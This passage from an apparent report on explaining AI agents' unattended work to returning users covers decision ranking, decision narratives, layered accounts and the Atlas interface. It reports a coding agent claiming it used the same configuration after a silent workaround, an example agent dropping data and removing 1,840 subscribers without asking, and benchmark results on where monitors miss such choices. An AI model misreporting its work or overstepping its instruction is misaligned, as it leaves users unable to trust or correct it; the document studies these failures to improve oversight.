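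Amir and Amir tested the method on agents that played a version of Pac-Man. To make each summary, their program ran 50 simulated games and kept five important moments, each in a clip of 40 consecutive states that showed what led up to it and what followed. Participants watched clips of agents of differing skill and chose an agent to play on their behalf. They chose the better player more often when they saw important moments than when they saw random clips or clips from the start of play. The clips from the start showed what someone would see if they watched until they ran out of time, much as a returning user might read a log from the top.

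The most important moments tended to resemble one another. In an improved version, a new moment can replace only the most similar one already in the summary, which leaves room for less important moments of other kinds. This change helped participants further. An account of a run could do the same, so that ten decisions about misspelled addresses don't crowd out the one about the region column.

Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025). But *I Don't Think So* (2021) observes that two agents can act alike in the important states, and so produce similar HIGHLIGHTS summaries, even if one is much better overall. A list of an agent's main decisions may likewise reveal little about the quality of its routine work. For example, the implementation error that the research engineer described in the *Atlas* interviews could have been missing from even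 an impeccable list of decisions.

An agent built on a language model normally has no Q-values to compare. The model calculates how likely each next piece of text is, not how well the task will turn out, and an instruction such as "move the subscribers" comes with no numerical reward. The formula also needs a known set of actions. Pac-Man has at most four in any state, but an agent that can write any command could always have done something disastrous, such as deleting the whole list, so nearly every step would count as important.

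The gap between best and worst is also not quite what a returning user needs. Braking for a pedestrian scores very highly, but no passenger would ask why the car braked. The user needs to see decisions where a sensible person might have chosen differently. Without a formula, whoever prepares the account can ask four questions about each decision:

- How different would the result have been under a reasonable alternative?
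- Can the user still reverse the decision, and until when?
- Does it depart from the instruction?
- Does the right choice depend on what this particular user prefers?

For messages that users see while an agent works, Yocco sorts decisions by impact and reversibility. A serious, irreversible decision needs the user's permission beforehand, while a serious but reversible one can go ahead if the user gets a notice and a way to undo it. But a user who returns later can no longer give permission beforehand, and reversibility mainly determines how urgently they need to hear about the decision.

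*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) labels a coding agent's decision as one it must disclose if, among other things, the decision broke an explicit constraint, changed the meaning of the task, or would probably have led the user to choose differently. A lower label covers choices that are easier to revise but still affect, for example, cost or quality. Language models drafted these labels and people then reviewed them. The reviewers kept the draft label in only 75 of 100 cases, so a model's ranking of decisions needs checking too.

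One of their test cases shows why the user's preferences need a separate question. An agent had to pick the best-performing setting for a classifier, and the plan mentioned both accuracy and recall (the share of true cases that the classifier finds) without ranking them. One setting had 70 percent accuracy and found every true case. Another had 80 percent accuracy but found only a third of them. The agent chose the second and explained its assumption afterwards. Neither choice is a mistake, and technical skill could not determine which one the user wanted.

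### How well monitors find unreported choices

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test whether a monitor (here, a language model that reviews an agent's work) can find consequential choices that the user was never asked about. The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each, all from software engineering.

The part called SpecGAP deletes four or five requirements from the written specification of a finished program. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened specification no longer specifies, such as how to score unanswered questions in a test. SilentSwap leaves the specification unchanged and alters five behaviours in the code so that it contradicts the specification but still passes its existing tests. In one example, the code accepts answers with a similar meaning where the specification requires an exact match.

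FeedbackTrace comes closest to a returning user's situation. It uses real sessions in which a developer objected to something a coding agent had done, such as a cleanup that risked deleting saved data the developer wanted to keep. The monitor gets only the part of the session before the objection and has to identify the decision the developer objected to.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first on the raw material and then with a tool they built, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG). For a session log, EBG groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, arranges the groups by task, and keeps a pointer to every original entry. It groups them by fixed rules, without a language model.

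| Part | What the score measures | Lowest and highest of eight models, raw material | Lowest and highest with EBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the unspecified behaviours without adding wrong ones | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Describing the changed behaviours correctly | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Naming the decision, its effect and what the user should confirm | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

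A perfect score is 1. Partial answers earn half credit, and a SilentSwap example earns nothing unless the monitor describes at least four of the five changes correctly, so the scores don't equal the share of decisions found. For FeedbackTrace, the analysis of failures in three of the models is more informative. Even with EBG, these monitors missed the decision or described it incompletely in 55 to 59 of the 100 sessions according to one of the two language models that graded the answers, and in 65 or 66 according to the other.

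In every one of those failures, the monitor received the entries that revealed the decision but did not recognise what they meant. The same was true of roughly 70 to 80 percent of the failures in the other two parts. In the rest, the monitor never saw the relevant file or passage. With raw logs, the three monitors did worse on longer sessions, picking out at least one of the right entries in 67 percent of the shortest third of sessions and 42 percent of the longest third.

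False alarms were common too. In a separate test, half the sessions contained a decision worth disclosing and half did not. With EBG, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert in 94 percent of the sessions that contained one and 84 percent of those that did not, so its alerts carried almost no information. GLM-5.3 had a false alarm rate of 16 percent but caught only 54 percent of the real cases.

These results may understate what monitors can do, because Sun and colleagues ran the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low. But the test was also easier than real use in one way, because each FeedbackTrace session contained exactly one decision to find, whereas the newsletter run has four. The sessions also come from developers who noticed a problem and objected, so this part of the benchmark leaves out choices that no user noticed. SilentSwap partly fills this gap because its hidden changes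 are planted.

For now, a designer can use a monitor to propose decisions but can't rely on it to find them all. Grouping the log's steps before the monitor reads them takes little work and usually helps slightly.

Sun and colleagues also ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on five research tasks, once with an EBG-based review and once without. In one task, a permission error made the agent switch to a backup method that handled random numbers differently from the earlier experiment it was meant to match. Without the review, the agent mentioned the backup method but reported that it had used the same configuration and seed. With the review, it found the difference, corrected it and reran the comparison. One pair of runs per task is weak evidence, but here, as with the newsletter agent and the region column, the agent worked around an error and continued as if the workaround were equivalent.

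### Reducing 212 steps to four decisions

The newsletter run contains 131 reads, which changed nothing. They may be evidence for a decision but can't be the decision itself, so whoever prepares the account can set them aside. That leaves 81 steps, which fall into five groups by purpose:

- 12 steps exported the list from the old provider;
- 23 cleaned it;
- 27 prepared and attempted the imports;
- 11 compared the imported rows with the uploaded file;
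- 8 dealt with notes and the final report.

A group contains a decision if the agent could have done something else that would have changed the result. The agent had no real choice in the export. The cleaning included the rule that removed 1,840 people, along with small repairs that no user would dispute, such as removing stray spaces. The region column was dropped during the imports. Comparing the imported rows with the wrong file did not change the result, so it matters for checking the final report but not for this list of decisions.

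This yields two decisions. The log has no steps for skipping the test mailing or leaving the old account open, because in both cases the agent did nothing. To find these omissions, someone has to compare the log with what a careful person would do when changing mail providers, such as sending a test message and deciding what to do with the old account.

A missing entry is also weaker evidence than an entry. Nian and colleagues warn that readers often can't tell from a log whether something didn't happen or just wasn't recorded. Here, the new provider's list of sent messages would show whether the agent sent a test.

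| Rank | Decision | Effect on the result | Can the user reverse it? | Departure from the instruction? | Depends on the user's preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left out 1,840 addresses | One subscriber in seven gets no newsletter | Yes, while the old account exists | Yes | Yes, reach against delivery |
| 2 | Dropped the region column | Regional editions can't go out | Yes, while the old account exists | Arguably | Yes, if they send regional editions |
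| 3 | Skipped the test mailing | A sending fault could go unnoticed | Yes, until the next issue | No, but unusual | Hardly |
| 4 | Kept the old account open | Perhaps another month's fee | Yes, at any time | No | Slightly |

The order of the middle two decisions is debatable. An owner who sends everyone the same edition could ignore the region column and would care more about the test. Considered alone, the old account matters least, but the user can reverse the top two decisions only while it exists. A summary that listed only the top three would leave out what makes the top two reversible, so a ranking has to reflect how decisions depend on each other.

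A filter that kept only failed steps and deletions, where trouble tends to show up, would have missed the most important decision on this list, which was to remove the 1,840 people. The agent removed them by saving a script and running it, and both steps succeeded. It also didn't delete anything, since the addresses are still in the old account. The filter would have found the two failed imports, and through them the region column.

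The result of step 59 shows that 13,000 rows went in and 11,160 came out. A filter that also flagged any step whose output had fewer records than its input would have caught this. The same check might have caught the experiment that ran on 20 samples instead of 2,000, if the log recorded both numbers.

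## Writing the decision narrative

The four decisions that mattered in the newsletter run still have to be explained to a user who was asleep when the agent made them. A decision narrative recounts a run decision by decision, giving what the agent chose, the alternatives, the reasons, and the result. The table lists the eight parts each decision needs, in order, with the skipped test mailing as an example.

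| Part | What the user learns | The skipped test mailing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the agent was trying to do | Move the subscribers to the new provider |
| Situation | What it knew when the choice came up | The provider had accepted 11,160 rows, and nobody had sent a message through it |
| Options | What else it could have done | Send a test message, as people commonly do (the log doesn't show whether the agent considered it) |
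| Choice | What it did | Ended the run without a test |
| Reason | Why it did that | None recorded |
| Evidence | Where to check | The new provider's list of sent messages is empty |
| Consequence | What is different as a result | A sending fault would first appear when the next issue goes out |
| What remains | What the user has to do or decide, and by when | Send a test before the next issue |

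The goal comes first in the narrative because readers can judge a choice only by what the agent was trying to achieve, and the researchers in the *Atlas* interviews had trouble connecting choices to goals on their own.

The situation should include only what the agent had found out by the time it made the decision. When it dropped the region column, it had found out that two imports had failed, but not whether the owner sent regional editions. Mentioning the regional editions in the situation would make the agent look careless. They belong under the consequence, because leaving them out there would make the choice look harmless.

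The log does not record why the agent skipped the test, and the narrative should include that fact. Writing that the agent wanted to avoid bothering subscribers would be a guess, even though it sounds plausible. A user who knows that no reason was recorded can judge the choice by its result.

Writers easily forget the last part because the agent's run is over, but it may be the only part the owner needs to act on.

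### The same events as a list and as a narrative

The log has 18 entries from step 141 to step 158. Only the four already shown, from the first failed import to the successful one, concern the region column.

This list shows the order of events and the immediate cause of a failure better than any narrative. It gives the error at each attempt and shows that the agent tried the column twice before giving up on it. A developer repairing the import needs those entries word for word.

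But the list doesn't show why the agent took each step. The entry for step 156 would look the same whether dropping the column was the agent's first idea or its last resort, and whether or not it had considered waiting for the owner. A narrative can include this information if somebody recorded it, and can show the choice alongside the original instruction. However, it leaves out the other 14 entries, so the reader has to either trust that none of them mattered or check them.

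Turning log entries into sentences isn't enough to produce a decision narrative. Rosenthal and colleagues give an example of their office robot's most detailed style of description, in which the robot started from office 3201, then went through a corridor, then took the lift, and so on through seven segments to office 7416. The description joins all the events with "then" and never uses "because". *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) also uses "narrative" for a sequence of events in ordinary sentences, and "explanation" for the smaller set of events that caused the one somebody asks about. A decision narrative is closer to what that paper calls an explanation, with the rejected options added.

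Some evidence suggests that people find trouble faster with narration than with raw records. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents RONAR, a system that uses a language model to narrate a household robot's work. In one study, participants had to identify when each of four failures happened and explain it, in a task where the robot puts a cup in the sink. They worked with plain video, video plus all the sensor readings, selected frames, or selected frames with narration. They were considerably faster with narration than with plain video, at similar accuracy. Adding the sensor readings to the video did not make them more accurate.

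Only 24 people took part in the user studies, with one robot in one home. The failures were also breakdowns in navigating, handling or detecting things. A breakdown is probably easier to recognise than a defensible choice the user would have made differently, such as dropping a column to make an import succeed.

### Two practices for people who were absent

Software teams have long had to explain choices to people who were not there. Someone who joins a project may find a strange design choice after the people who made it have left or forgotten why. In *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011), which proposed the architecture decision record, Michael Nygard writes that without the reasons, the newcomer can only accept or reverse the choice blindly. The newcomer may then keep a choice that no longer makes sense or break something that the choice was protecting.

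The newsletter's owner is in the same position with the 1,840 addresses. If they put everyone back without knowing that this could send the newsletter to spam folders, they might damage delivery to the readers who do open it.

Nygard's record is one or two pages long and covers a single decision. It has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. The context describes the competing pressures in neutral language. The decision is in full sentences and the active voice, which makes it hard to hide who decided. The consequences include the bad ones. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), on Martin Fowler's website, recommends also listing every serious alternative with its pros and cons, how confident the team is in the decision, and what change in circumstances should make the team reconsider it.

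The status line needs adapting for delegated runs. A team marks a decision "proposed" while people discuss it and "accepted" once they agree, but an agent in a delegated run has already acted on decisions that nobody accepted. "Carried out, not yet approved" would be a more accurate status, and it would remind the owner that the decision still needs their approval.

Decision records are popular, but there is little evidence that they work. Nygard's article reports that, over a few months, six to ten developers had joined projects that used them, and all appreciated the context. *One Size Fits All?* (2026), which compares several templates, notes that evidence on how well people understand and use them is still scarce.

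*Lore* (2026) observes that these records explain large choices, such as picking one database over another, but not small ones, such as why a particular function handles errors as it does. Small choices are far more numerous, and teams lose the reasons for them most often. *Lore* proposes writing the reasons into the note that programmers save with each change to the code, so that the reasons stay with the change. Dropping a column after an error is a small choice of this kind, as was the sample limit of 20 in the *Atlas* interviews.

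In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), architects in a focus group reported letting AI draft these records but insisted on human judgment for the rationale. A returning user can't divide the work that way, because the agent has already made the decision and supplied the rationale. The user can only judge whether the rationale is good enough.

At every change of shift, hospital staff hand patients over to colleagues who were absent during the previous shift. I-PASS is a fixed order for this handover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

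*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports on a nine-hospital trial that compared error rates before and after resident doctors adopted the method. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm that better care would have avoided, fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if the new handovers caused the other declines. Handovers took almost the same time as before, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

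A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the hospitals, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine. The hospitals also introduced training, observation by senior staff and a campaign to keep the method going, so the fixed order can't be credited with all of the improvement. Better documents also don't guarantee better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 handovers and found that eight of nine quality elements were still better after 18 months, but readmission and complication rates did not differ significantly.

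The comparison with agents has its own limits. A doctor going off shift mainly reports a patient's condition and what to do next, and isn't asking a colleague to approve the night's decisions. The incoming doctor is also trained and will soon see the patient, whereas the newsletter's owner may not open the new provider's website for a week. The trial therefore supports using a fixed set of parts and an explicit list of things to do, but it provides no evidence on whether including reasons and rejected options helps.

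In the last element of I-PASS, the receiver repeats back what they heard, but nobody has to do this with a final report. An agent could imitate it where a misunderstanding would do the most harm, for example by asking the owner to confirm that 1,840 addresses exist only in the old account before closing it. This is a guess at what would help, because a doctor who mishears can be corrected immediately, while the agent may wait days for an answer.

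### Vocabulary, scope and detail

Accurate narratives of the same decision can read very differently. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the differences along three dimensions, which a writer or a program can set separately.

Abstraction is the choice of vocabulary. The robot described a route in map coordinates at the lowest level, then in angles and distances, then in left and right turns, and in named rooms and corridors at the highest level. In the newsletter run, the lowest level would be the text of the import error and the highest would be "your readers' regions are missing".

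Locality is the part of the events that the narrative covers. For the robot, it could be the whole route, one floor, or the area around one office. For the newsletter, it could be the whole night, the import, or what happened to one reader who complained.

Specificity is the amount of detail. The robot could give a general picture of the route, a summary with one phrase for each floor, or a detailed narrative of every segment.

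Because the dimensions are independent, a short account isn't necessarily simple. "Validation error, field 'region', step 149" is short, but the owner may not understand any of it. The robot's short example, "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor", is local but still expressed in measurements.

Rosenthal and colleagues evaluated their program on 24 routes by counting the words in the robot's descriptions. Nobody tested whether people understood them. General pictures took 10 to 18 words on average, summaries 14 to 21, and detailed narratives 55 to 104. General pictures and summaries were similar in length because half of the routes stayed on one floor, where a summary by floor is the same as a general picture. A summary has to be divided where events differ. An hourly summary of the newsletter run would put both failed imports and the dropped column into consecutive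 hours of the night without separating them from routine work, so it is better to write one passage per decision.

Wang and colleagues reduced the choice to three modes. Alert mode narrates only what needs the user's attention. Info mode gives a few sentences on what the robot observed, its condition and its plan, without numbers or part names. Debug mode includes everything, down to numerical values.

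Info mode seems right for the newsletter's owner, but its ban on numbers would turn "1,840 of 13,000 addresses" into "some addresses", and the owner would find the exact figures very useful. It makes more sense to exclude numbers about the agent's internals, the equivalent of a robot's joint angles, and keep numbers about the user's own things.

RONAR also gives the language model its earlier narration each time it writes a new passage, so that it doesn't repeat itself. This suits a user who is following along, but a returning user needs an account written with the whole run in view, which doesn't report "the import failed, trying again" as if it had just happened. No mode can restore what the system has already discarded. RONAR narrates selected moments, and the best selection method Wang and colleagues tried, other than keeping every frame, captured 74 percent of the failures.

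Yan and colleagues describe what one belief-desire-intention agent, the kind of program in the coffee example, did at three levels of abstraction. The implementation level is for developers and uses the terms of the programming language, such as a plan selected or an action finished. The design level is for the system's designers and uses the terms beliefs, goals and intentions. The domain level is for end users and describes what they wanted from the system.

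Mapping rules combine several events at one level into a single event at the next, and a user can pick an event at any level and ask for its cause. At the design level, for instance, an intention causes an action and a goal causes the intention. For the region column, the levels might read roughly like this:

- implementation: the import action failed, and the agent selected another plan;
- design: the agent gave up its goal of importing the regions and kept its goal of importing the addresses;
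- domain: the owner can't send regional editions from the new provider.

The prototype covers the implementation and design levels and leaves the domain level for future work. Returning users need the domain level most, but it is also the hardest to automate, because getting from "no region column" to "no regional editions" requires knowing what the owner does with the data. Yan and colleagues suggest taking such knowledge from written use cases, which describe what users want to do with a system, but the newsletter's owner wrote only one instruction.

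Neither the three dimensions nor the three modes require a reason, so a description can be at the right level for its reader and still not explain why the agent made its decision. The writer therefore has to settle the eight parts before the wording.

### When the story is convincing and wrong

The main objection to narratives is that a coherent story persuades people whether or not it is true. A narrative connects each event to the next, and a reader who feels that everything fits may not check whether it happened. Reviewers can similarly approve a wrong result because the process behind it looks reasonable. A list of steps is tedious to read, but it doesn't have a story's persuasive effect.

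Language models make the objection stronger because they write fluently whether or not the facts support what they write. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma in robotics. Narratives generated from a formal knowledge base tend to be truthful but wordy and hard to read, while language models produce readable text that may have no basis in the robot's knowledge.

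One approach divides the work between a knowledge base and a language model. The knowledge base supplies a comparison of two runs of a task, covering their cost, duration and number of steps, and the language model only rewrites it. On automatic measures, the rewritten explanations were shorter and more readable than the originals and stayed close to them in meaning. However, a rewrite can score well on similarity with one wrong number in it, and comparing it with the original would not catch an error that was already in the original.

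*Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the multi-level framework, in which the agent narrates its beliefs and desires in the first person so that users can follow its reasoning and possibly identify with it. This may help a designer who is trying to understand a program, but it seems a poor idea for someone who has to decide whether to accept the program's work, because it invites them to take the agent's side.

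None of these projects compared a false narrative with a false list, so we don't know how much the story form adds to the danger. But the objection is plausible enough to plan for.

A narrative doesn't have to be smooth. It can include the options the agent rejected, the attempts that failed and the doubts that remain. The 2023 framework has a sentence template for an agent that gives up a desire because its intention failed, but neither of the two levels its templates cover has one for a rejected option. Decision records include more. Cognitect calls for negative consequences beside positive ones, and *Architecture Decision Record* calls for alternatives and a level of confidence. Each of these details gives the reader something to disagree with. An owner who reads that the agent considered waiting until morning can think "yes, you should have", which is hard to do when the account presents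 dropping the column as just the next step.

The parts of the narrative have to be compulsory, because otherwise a writer can leave out whatever doesn't fit the story. When every part is required, a missing option or an unknown cause leaves a visible gap.

The reply only partly answers the objection. An agent can still pick weak alternatives, or admit to a trivial doubt and seem honest for it. Requiring a reason also makes a language model more likely to invent one where none existed, and no format can establish whether a stated reason is the real one. But if the narrative gives a step number for each claim that a reader can confirm in the log, the reader can reject the reason and still rely on those claims.

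### The region column, badly and well told

Suppose that the newsletter agent respelled the region names between the two failed imports, and that it left a short decision record at step 155. A poor narrative of what followed might read:

> During the import, I ran into a compatibility issue with the new provider. I removed all but the essential fields from the file, and the import then succeeded.

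A better one, in which the evidence appears as step numbers, would be:

> The imported subscribers have no region (carried out, not yet approved)
>
> You asked the agent to move your subscribers to the new provider. The provider rejected the file twice with an error in the "region" column (steps 141 and 149). Respelling the region names between attempts didn't help, and the agent never found the cause. It considered stopping until you were back, or importing the regions separately afterwards, but it expected a separate import to fail the same way (step 155). It removed the column and imported the rest (steps 156 and 158). Its recorded reason was that moving the addresses overnight mattered more than keeping the regions. Your instruction didn't cover that choice. None of the 11,160 imported subscribers now has a region, so you can't send regional editions from the new provider. The regions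 are still in the old account. If you use them, you'll need to restore them before the next issue and keep the old account open until you have.

Almost everything in the poor version is consistent with the log. There was a compatibility issue of a kind, the agent did try to fix it, and the import did complete. The faults are in the terms the version uses and where it ends.

"A compatibility issue" gives the owner nothing to look up. The better version names the column, the number of failures and the steps, so an owner who doubts the explanation can check it or pass the two step numbers to someone technical.

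"Careful troubleshooting" praises the work without describing it. The better version describes one attempt and makes clear that the cause is still unknown. This matters because the owner may run into the same error when putting the regions back.

"Optimised" describes a loss as an improvement, and "essential" presents the agent's preference as a fact about the data. Which fields are essential depends on what the owner does with them. In the better version, the agent states that it removed the column, that it chose to rank addresses above regions, and that the instruction did not specify a ranking, so an owner who disagrees can identify the choice they disagree with.

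The poor version lists no alternatives, so removing the column looks like the only option. The better version lists two and exposes a weakness in the agent's reasoning, because it shows that the agent expected a separate import to fail but never tried one. An owner or developer might well think a separate import is worth trying.

The poor version also uses "I", which invites the reader to sympathise with somebody who had a difficult night and coped. The better version uses "the agent" throughout. This is a precaution, not a finding, and the better version would still be far better than the poor one if it were written in the first person.

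Finally, the poor version ends with the successful import, which resolved the agent's difficulty but left the owner to deal with the missing regions. The better version names those regions in its heading, in case the owner reads no further, and returns to them at the end with the one urgent instruction, to leave the old account open.

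## Arranging the account in layers

The better passage about the region column is about 160 words long. Four passages like it, with the log entries behind them, would take several minutes to read for the newsletter's owner, who may just want to know whether everyone has moved. A layered account has a short top level and increasingly detailed levels below it, so a reader can stop early or keep going. Drill-down means moving from a statement in one level to the detail or evidence below it.

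### Overview first, details on demand

The best-known rule for this kind of design comes from research on graphical displays, in Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". He repeated the line once for each project in which he had rediscovered it. With a map of the United States, for example, a user sees the whole country, zooms in on a region, hides whatever doesn't matter and clicks on a city to read about it. Shneiderman considered the rule only a starting point and added other tasks, such as seeing how items relate and retracing one's own steps.

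The top layer of an account needs a line for each matter below it that the reader might want to open. An overview in Shneiderman's sense covers the entire collection. On a zoomed-out map, for example, a city shrinks to a dot, but the user can still see it and click on it. A written summary has no such markers unless the agent adds them. If the summary says only "All subscribers have been moved", the newsletter's owner has nothing to open and no sign that the agent treated 1,840 people differently.

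Shneiderman also wrote that showing an overview beside a detail view allows magnifications of 3 to 30 times, and that intermediate views allow larger ones. His figures are for pictures, but going straight from a one-sentence report to a log of 212 entries is like a large magnification with no intermediate view.

Progressive disclosure is a related idea, in which software hides advanced controls or information until the user asks for them. It dates back to the Xerox Star, an early office computer, and to early word processors, where it helped beginners make fewer mistakes. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, proposed using it for explanations after two studies of the E-meter, a web page that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured individual words by the mood the program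 associated with them.

In the first study, 74 people used both versions. Beforehand they expected the one with coloured words to be more accurate, but afterwards they split evenly, 37 to 37, over which they would use again. Some found the colours distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Others objected to how particular words were marked. One person's most negative thought was in the word "isolated", which the program had marked as unimportant. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge wrongly believed that it took the context of their writing into account. Both versions used the same model, which scored words one at a time.

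In the second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students. Half saw the colours as they typed, and half only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One student wanted to press the button again for further explanation, but there was none. Springer and Whittaker then sketched a design in which each press would reveal more: a sentence about the method, the few most influential words, the other words, and finally details of the data and the model. They did not test this design, so their paper is only indirect evidence that it works.

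Some of their advice doesn't suit a returning user. Springer and Whittaker suggest that people may benefit from simple initial feedback that hides possible errors, because it helps them form a rough idea of how the system works. That may be fine for a mood gauge, where a wrong rating does little harm. But a returning user is reading partly to find errors, so the account shouldn't hide them at the start.

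A more recent experiment, Anik and Bunt's *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (2026), did compare explanations shown all at once with explanations revealed in steps. It gave 32 people explanations of the data behind an AI system. According to the project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), the system recommended property, and each person saw either a summary or a detailed explanation in one of the two formats. People preferred the detailed explanations even though they took more mental effort. Revealing information in steps did not effectively reduce that effort, though people felt they learned more.

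This study was small and looked at a different task, but it weakens the common argument that layers make an account less tiring to read. A better argument is that layers help people find things. An owner who doubts the number 1,840 can go straight to the step that produced it without searching the other 211.

### What belongs in each layer

Many returning users currently get something close to two layers. For their experiment, Suh and colleagues built a comparison interface to represent how most researchers use coding agents, with a chat pane for the agent's messages beside a viewer for the files it had produced. A user of such an interface can read the closing message, scroll back through the transcript, or ask the agent to summarize anything in between. Of the 14 researchers in the experiment, 13 said they usually skim a run's outputs for whatever looks important, 12 said they ask follow-up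 questions, and only two said they read everything in order.

IF's *progressive disclosure* design pattern has three levels. The user sees that a task is complete, can open a screen showing which automated service completed it and when, and can then ask for digital proof. This helps someone who needs to know whom to complain to. But the user could go through all three levels without learning that the service had chosen between several ways of doing the task.

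An account of delegated work needs four layers.

| Layer | What the reader wants to know | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the work done, and do I have to do anything? | The result compared with the instruction, and one line for each matter that needs attention |
| Decisions | Would I have chosen the same? | One passage per decision, with the eight parts from goal to what remains |
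| Evidence | Did it happen as described? | The log entries, files, error messages and counts behind each passage |
| Step log | What else happened? | Every recorded action, in order and unedited |

The outcome layer should fit on one phone screen, since the owner may read it there. It should start with the result and leave out how hard the agent worked.

The evidence layer collects the log entries relevant to a decision, with the exact error messages. Step numbers in the decision passages aren't enough, because a link to step 141 takes the owner into a log where most of the entries that follow have nothing to do with the region column. Software should copy the relevant entries from the log without rewording, because if the agent paraphrases them, the owner can only check one of the agent's accounts against another.

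The log has no entry to copy for something the agent didn't do, so the layer needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the new provider's empty list of sent messages.

The layers should be linked in both directions. Downward links connect each line about the outcome to a decision, each claim about the decision to its evidence, and each piece of evidence to its place in the log. Upward links connect each log entry and output file to the decision it belongs to. They can use the provenance links described earlier, and they help anyone who starts from an error message or something odd in the result.

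The upward links also help a designer find gaps in the account. In the newsletter run, every step other than a read should link up to a decision or to a label such as "routine export". If a step sends a message or overwrites a file but has no upward link, the account does not cover it.

A reader who has followed several links also needs an easy way back. In Atlas, the interface Suh and colleagues built, links run in both directions, but one participant complained about having to remember where they had come from.

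### Building the hierarchy automatically

Nobody wants to arrange hundreds of log entries by hand after every run. Research on robots offers a way to automate the work. Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, built a system that answers questions about a robot's past, such as what it did on a certain day. The system stores the past as a history tree, with these levels from the bottom up:

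- the raw data at each moment, including camera images, sound, joint positions and the robot's current action;
- the objects in view and their positions relative to each other, such as a cup on a table;
- events, with a new one starting when the scene, the action or the goal changes or when somebody speaks;
- goals, each of which groups the events that served it and may contain smaller goals;
- summaries, which a language model writes by dividing the list of goals into consecutive stretches that belong together and describing each stretch.

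The program then has the model sort those summaries into groups and summarise each group, and repeats this until a single summary covers everything. If the model returns an invalid grouping, the program sends it the errors and prompts it again. After three failures, the program falls back to one summary of the whole list.

Each point in the tree starts closed, showing only its period and a short description. When someone asks a question, a language model opens the points that look relevant, closes those that turn out not to be, and goes down as far as the camera images if necessary. Bärmann and colleagues tested this on simulated household histories of up to 100 episodes, the longest spanning nearly two months, and on more than six hours of video. They report that it outperformed several simpler methods.

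The same procedure would work on a step log. The entries would be the raw data, each attempt to import the file would be an event, and the goals would be the five groups of steps described earlier, such as cleaning the list. But a history tree made this way would have two weaknesses as an account of the run.

Because the summaries cover consecutive stretches of time, the tree puts the removal of the 1,840 people and the flawed comparison hours later on separate branches. The owner needs to see them together.

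The other weakness is that the upper levels summarise summaries. If the model describes the cleaning steps as "cleaned the subscriber list", the summaries built on that description cannot include the 1,840, and a person or model reading from the top would have no reason to open that branch. This matters less for a robot that is answering a question, because the question narrows the search, but a returning user may not have a question yet. It is safer to pick out decisions from the log before any summarising and pass them directly to the top level.

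Some newer systems for AI agents use graphs, in which a step can connect to any number of others, not only to the group above it. Suh and colleagues describe two from 2026. AgentTrails turns a log into a graph of the dependencies between actions and outputs, and lets users compare several runs. Graph of Trace graphs a scientific agent's steps as it works, and experts found these graphs easier to interpret than raw dialogue and logs. A dependency graph could connect the removal at step 59 to the later comparison, because the upload file links them. Neither system is mainly for someone returning to a finished run, and Suh and colleagues wanted Atlas to fill that gap.

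### The trajectory tree in Atlas

Atlas displays a run as a tree with the user's research goal at its root. Each point below the root is one turn by the agent. Clicking on a point opens a card that describes what the agent did and why, what it produced, and how the step was meant to serve the goal. The tree branches where the agent had a choice. The branches show directions the agent pursued, directions it deferred, and directions it ruled out, with a reason for ruling out each one. In the zoomed-out view, ruled-out directions from the same point share a single tile to keep the tree readable. The user can also step through the turns in order.

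The run's outputs, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments, appear in separate views, including a table, a timeline and a graph. A user can go from an output to the turn that produced it and from there back to the goal.

Atlas gets its branches from notes that the agent writes. In two of the five phases of each research cycle, its instructions require a "Decision" note with two or three deferred alternatives. In the phase where the agent chooses what to concentrate on, it may omit them only if there was just one plausible path. This makes it harder for the agent to leave a choice unrecorded, but it also puts pressure on the agent to supply alternatives it never seriously considered. The runs in the experiment averaged 22 deferred options over 16 turns, and some of those may exist only because the instructions required them.

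The notes also deal mainly with research directions. In an invented scenario that Suh and colleagues use to introduce Atlas, a researcher has to open the experiment and read its code and results to discover that the agent chose an overly strict scoring measure. The tree could omit a sample limit of 20 in the same way, so it covers only part of what belongs in the decision layer.

Atlas also lets an agent ask the user about an unplanned choice with serious consequences and then end its turn, which would be useful in other systems. If the user doesn't answer soon, the run continues with a default agreed beforehand. The outcome layer should then include both the question the user missed and the default that took effect.

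### The controlled study of Atlas

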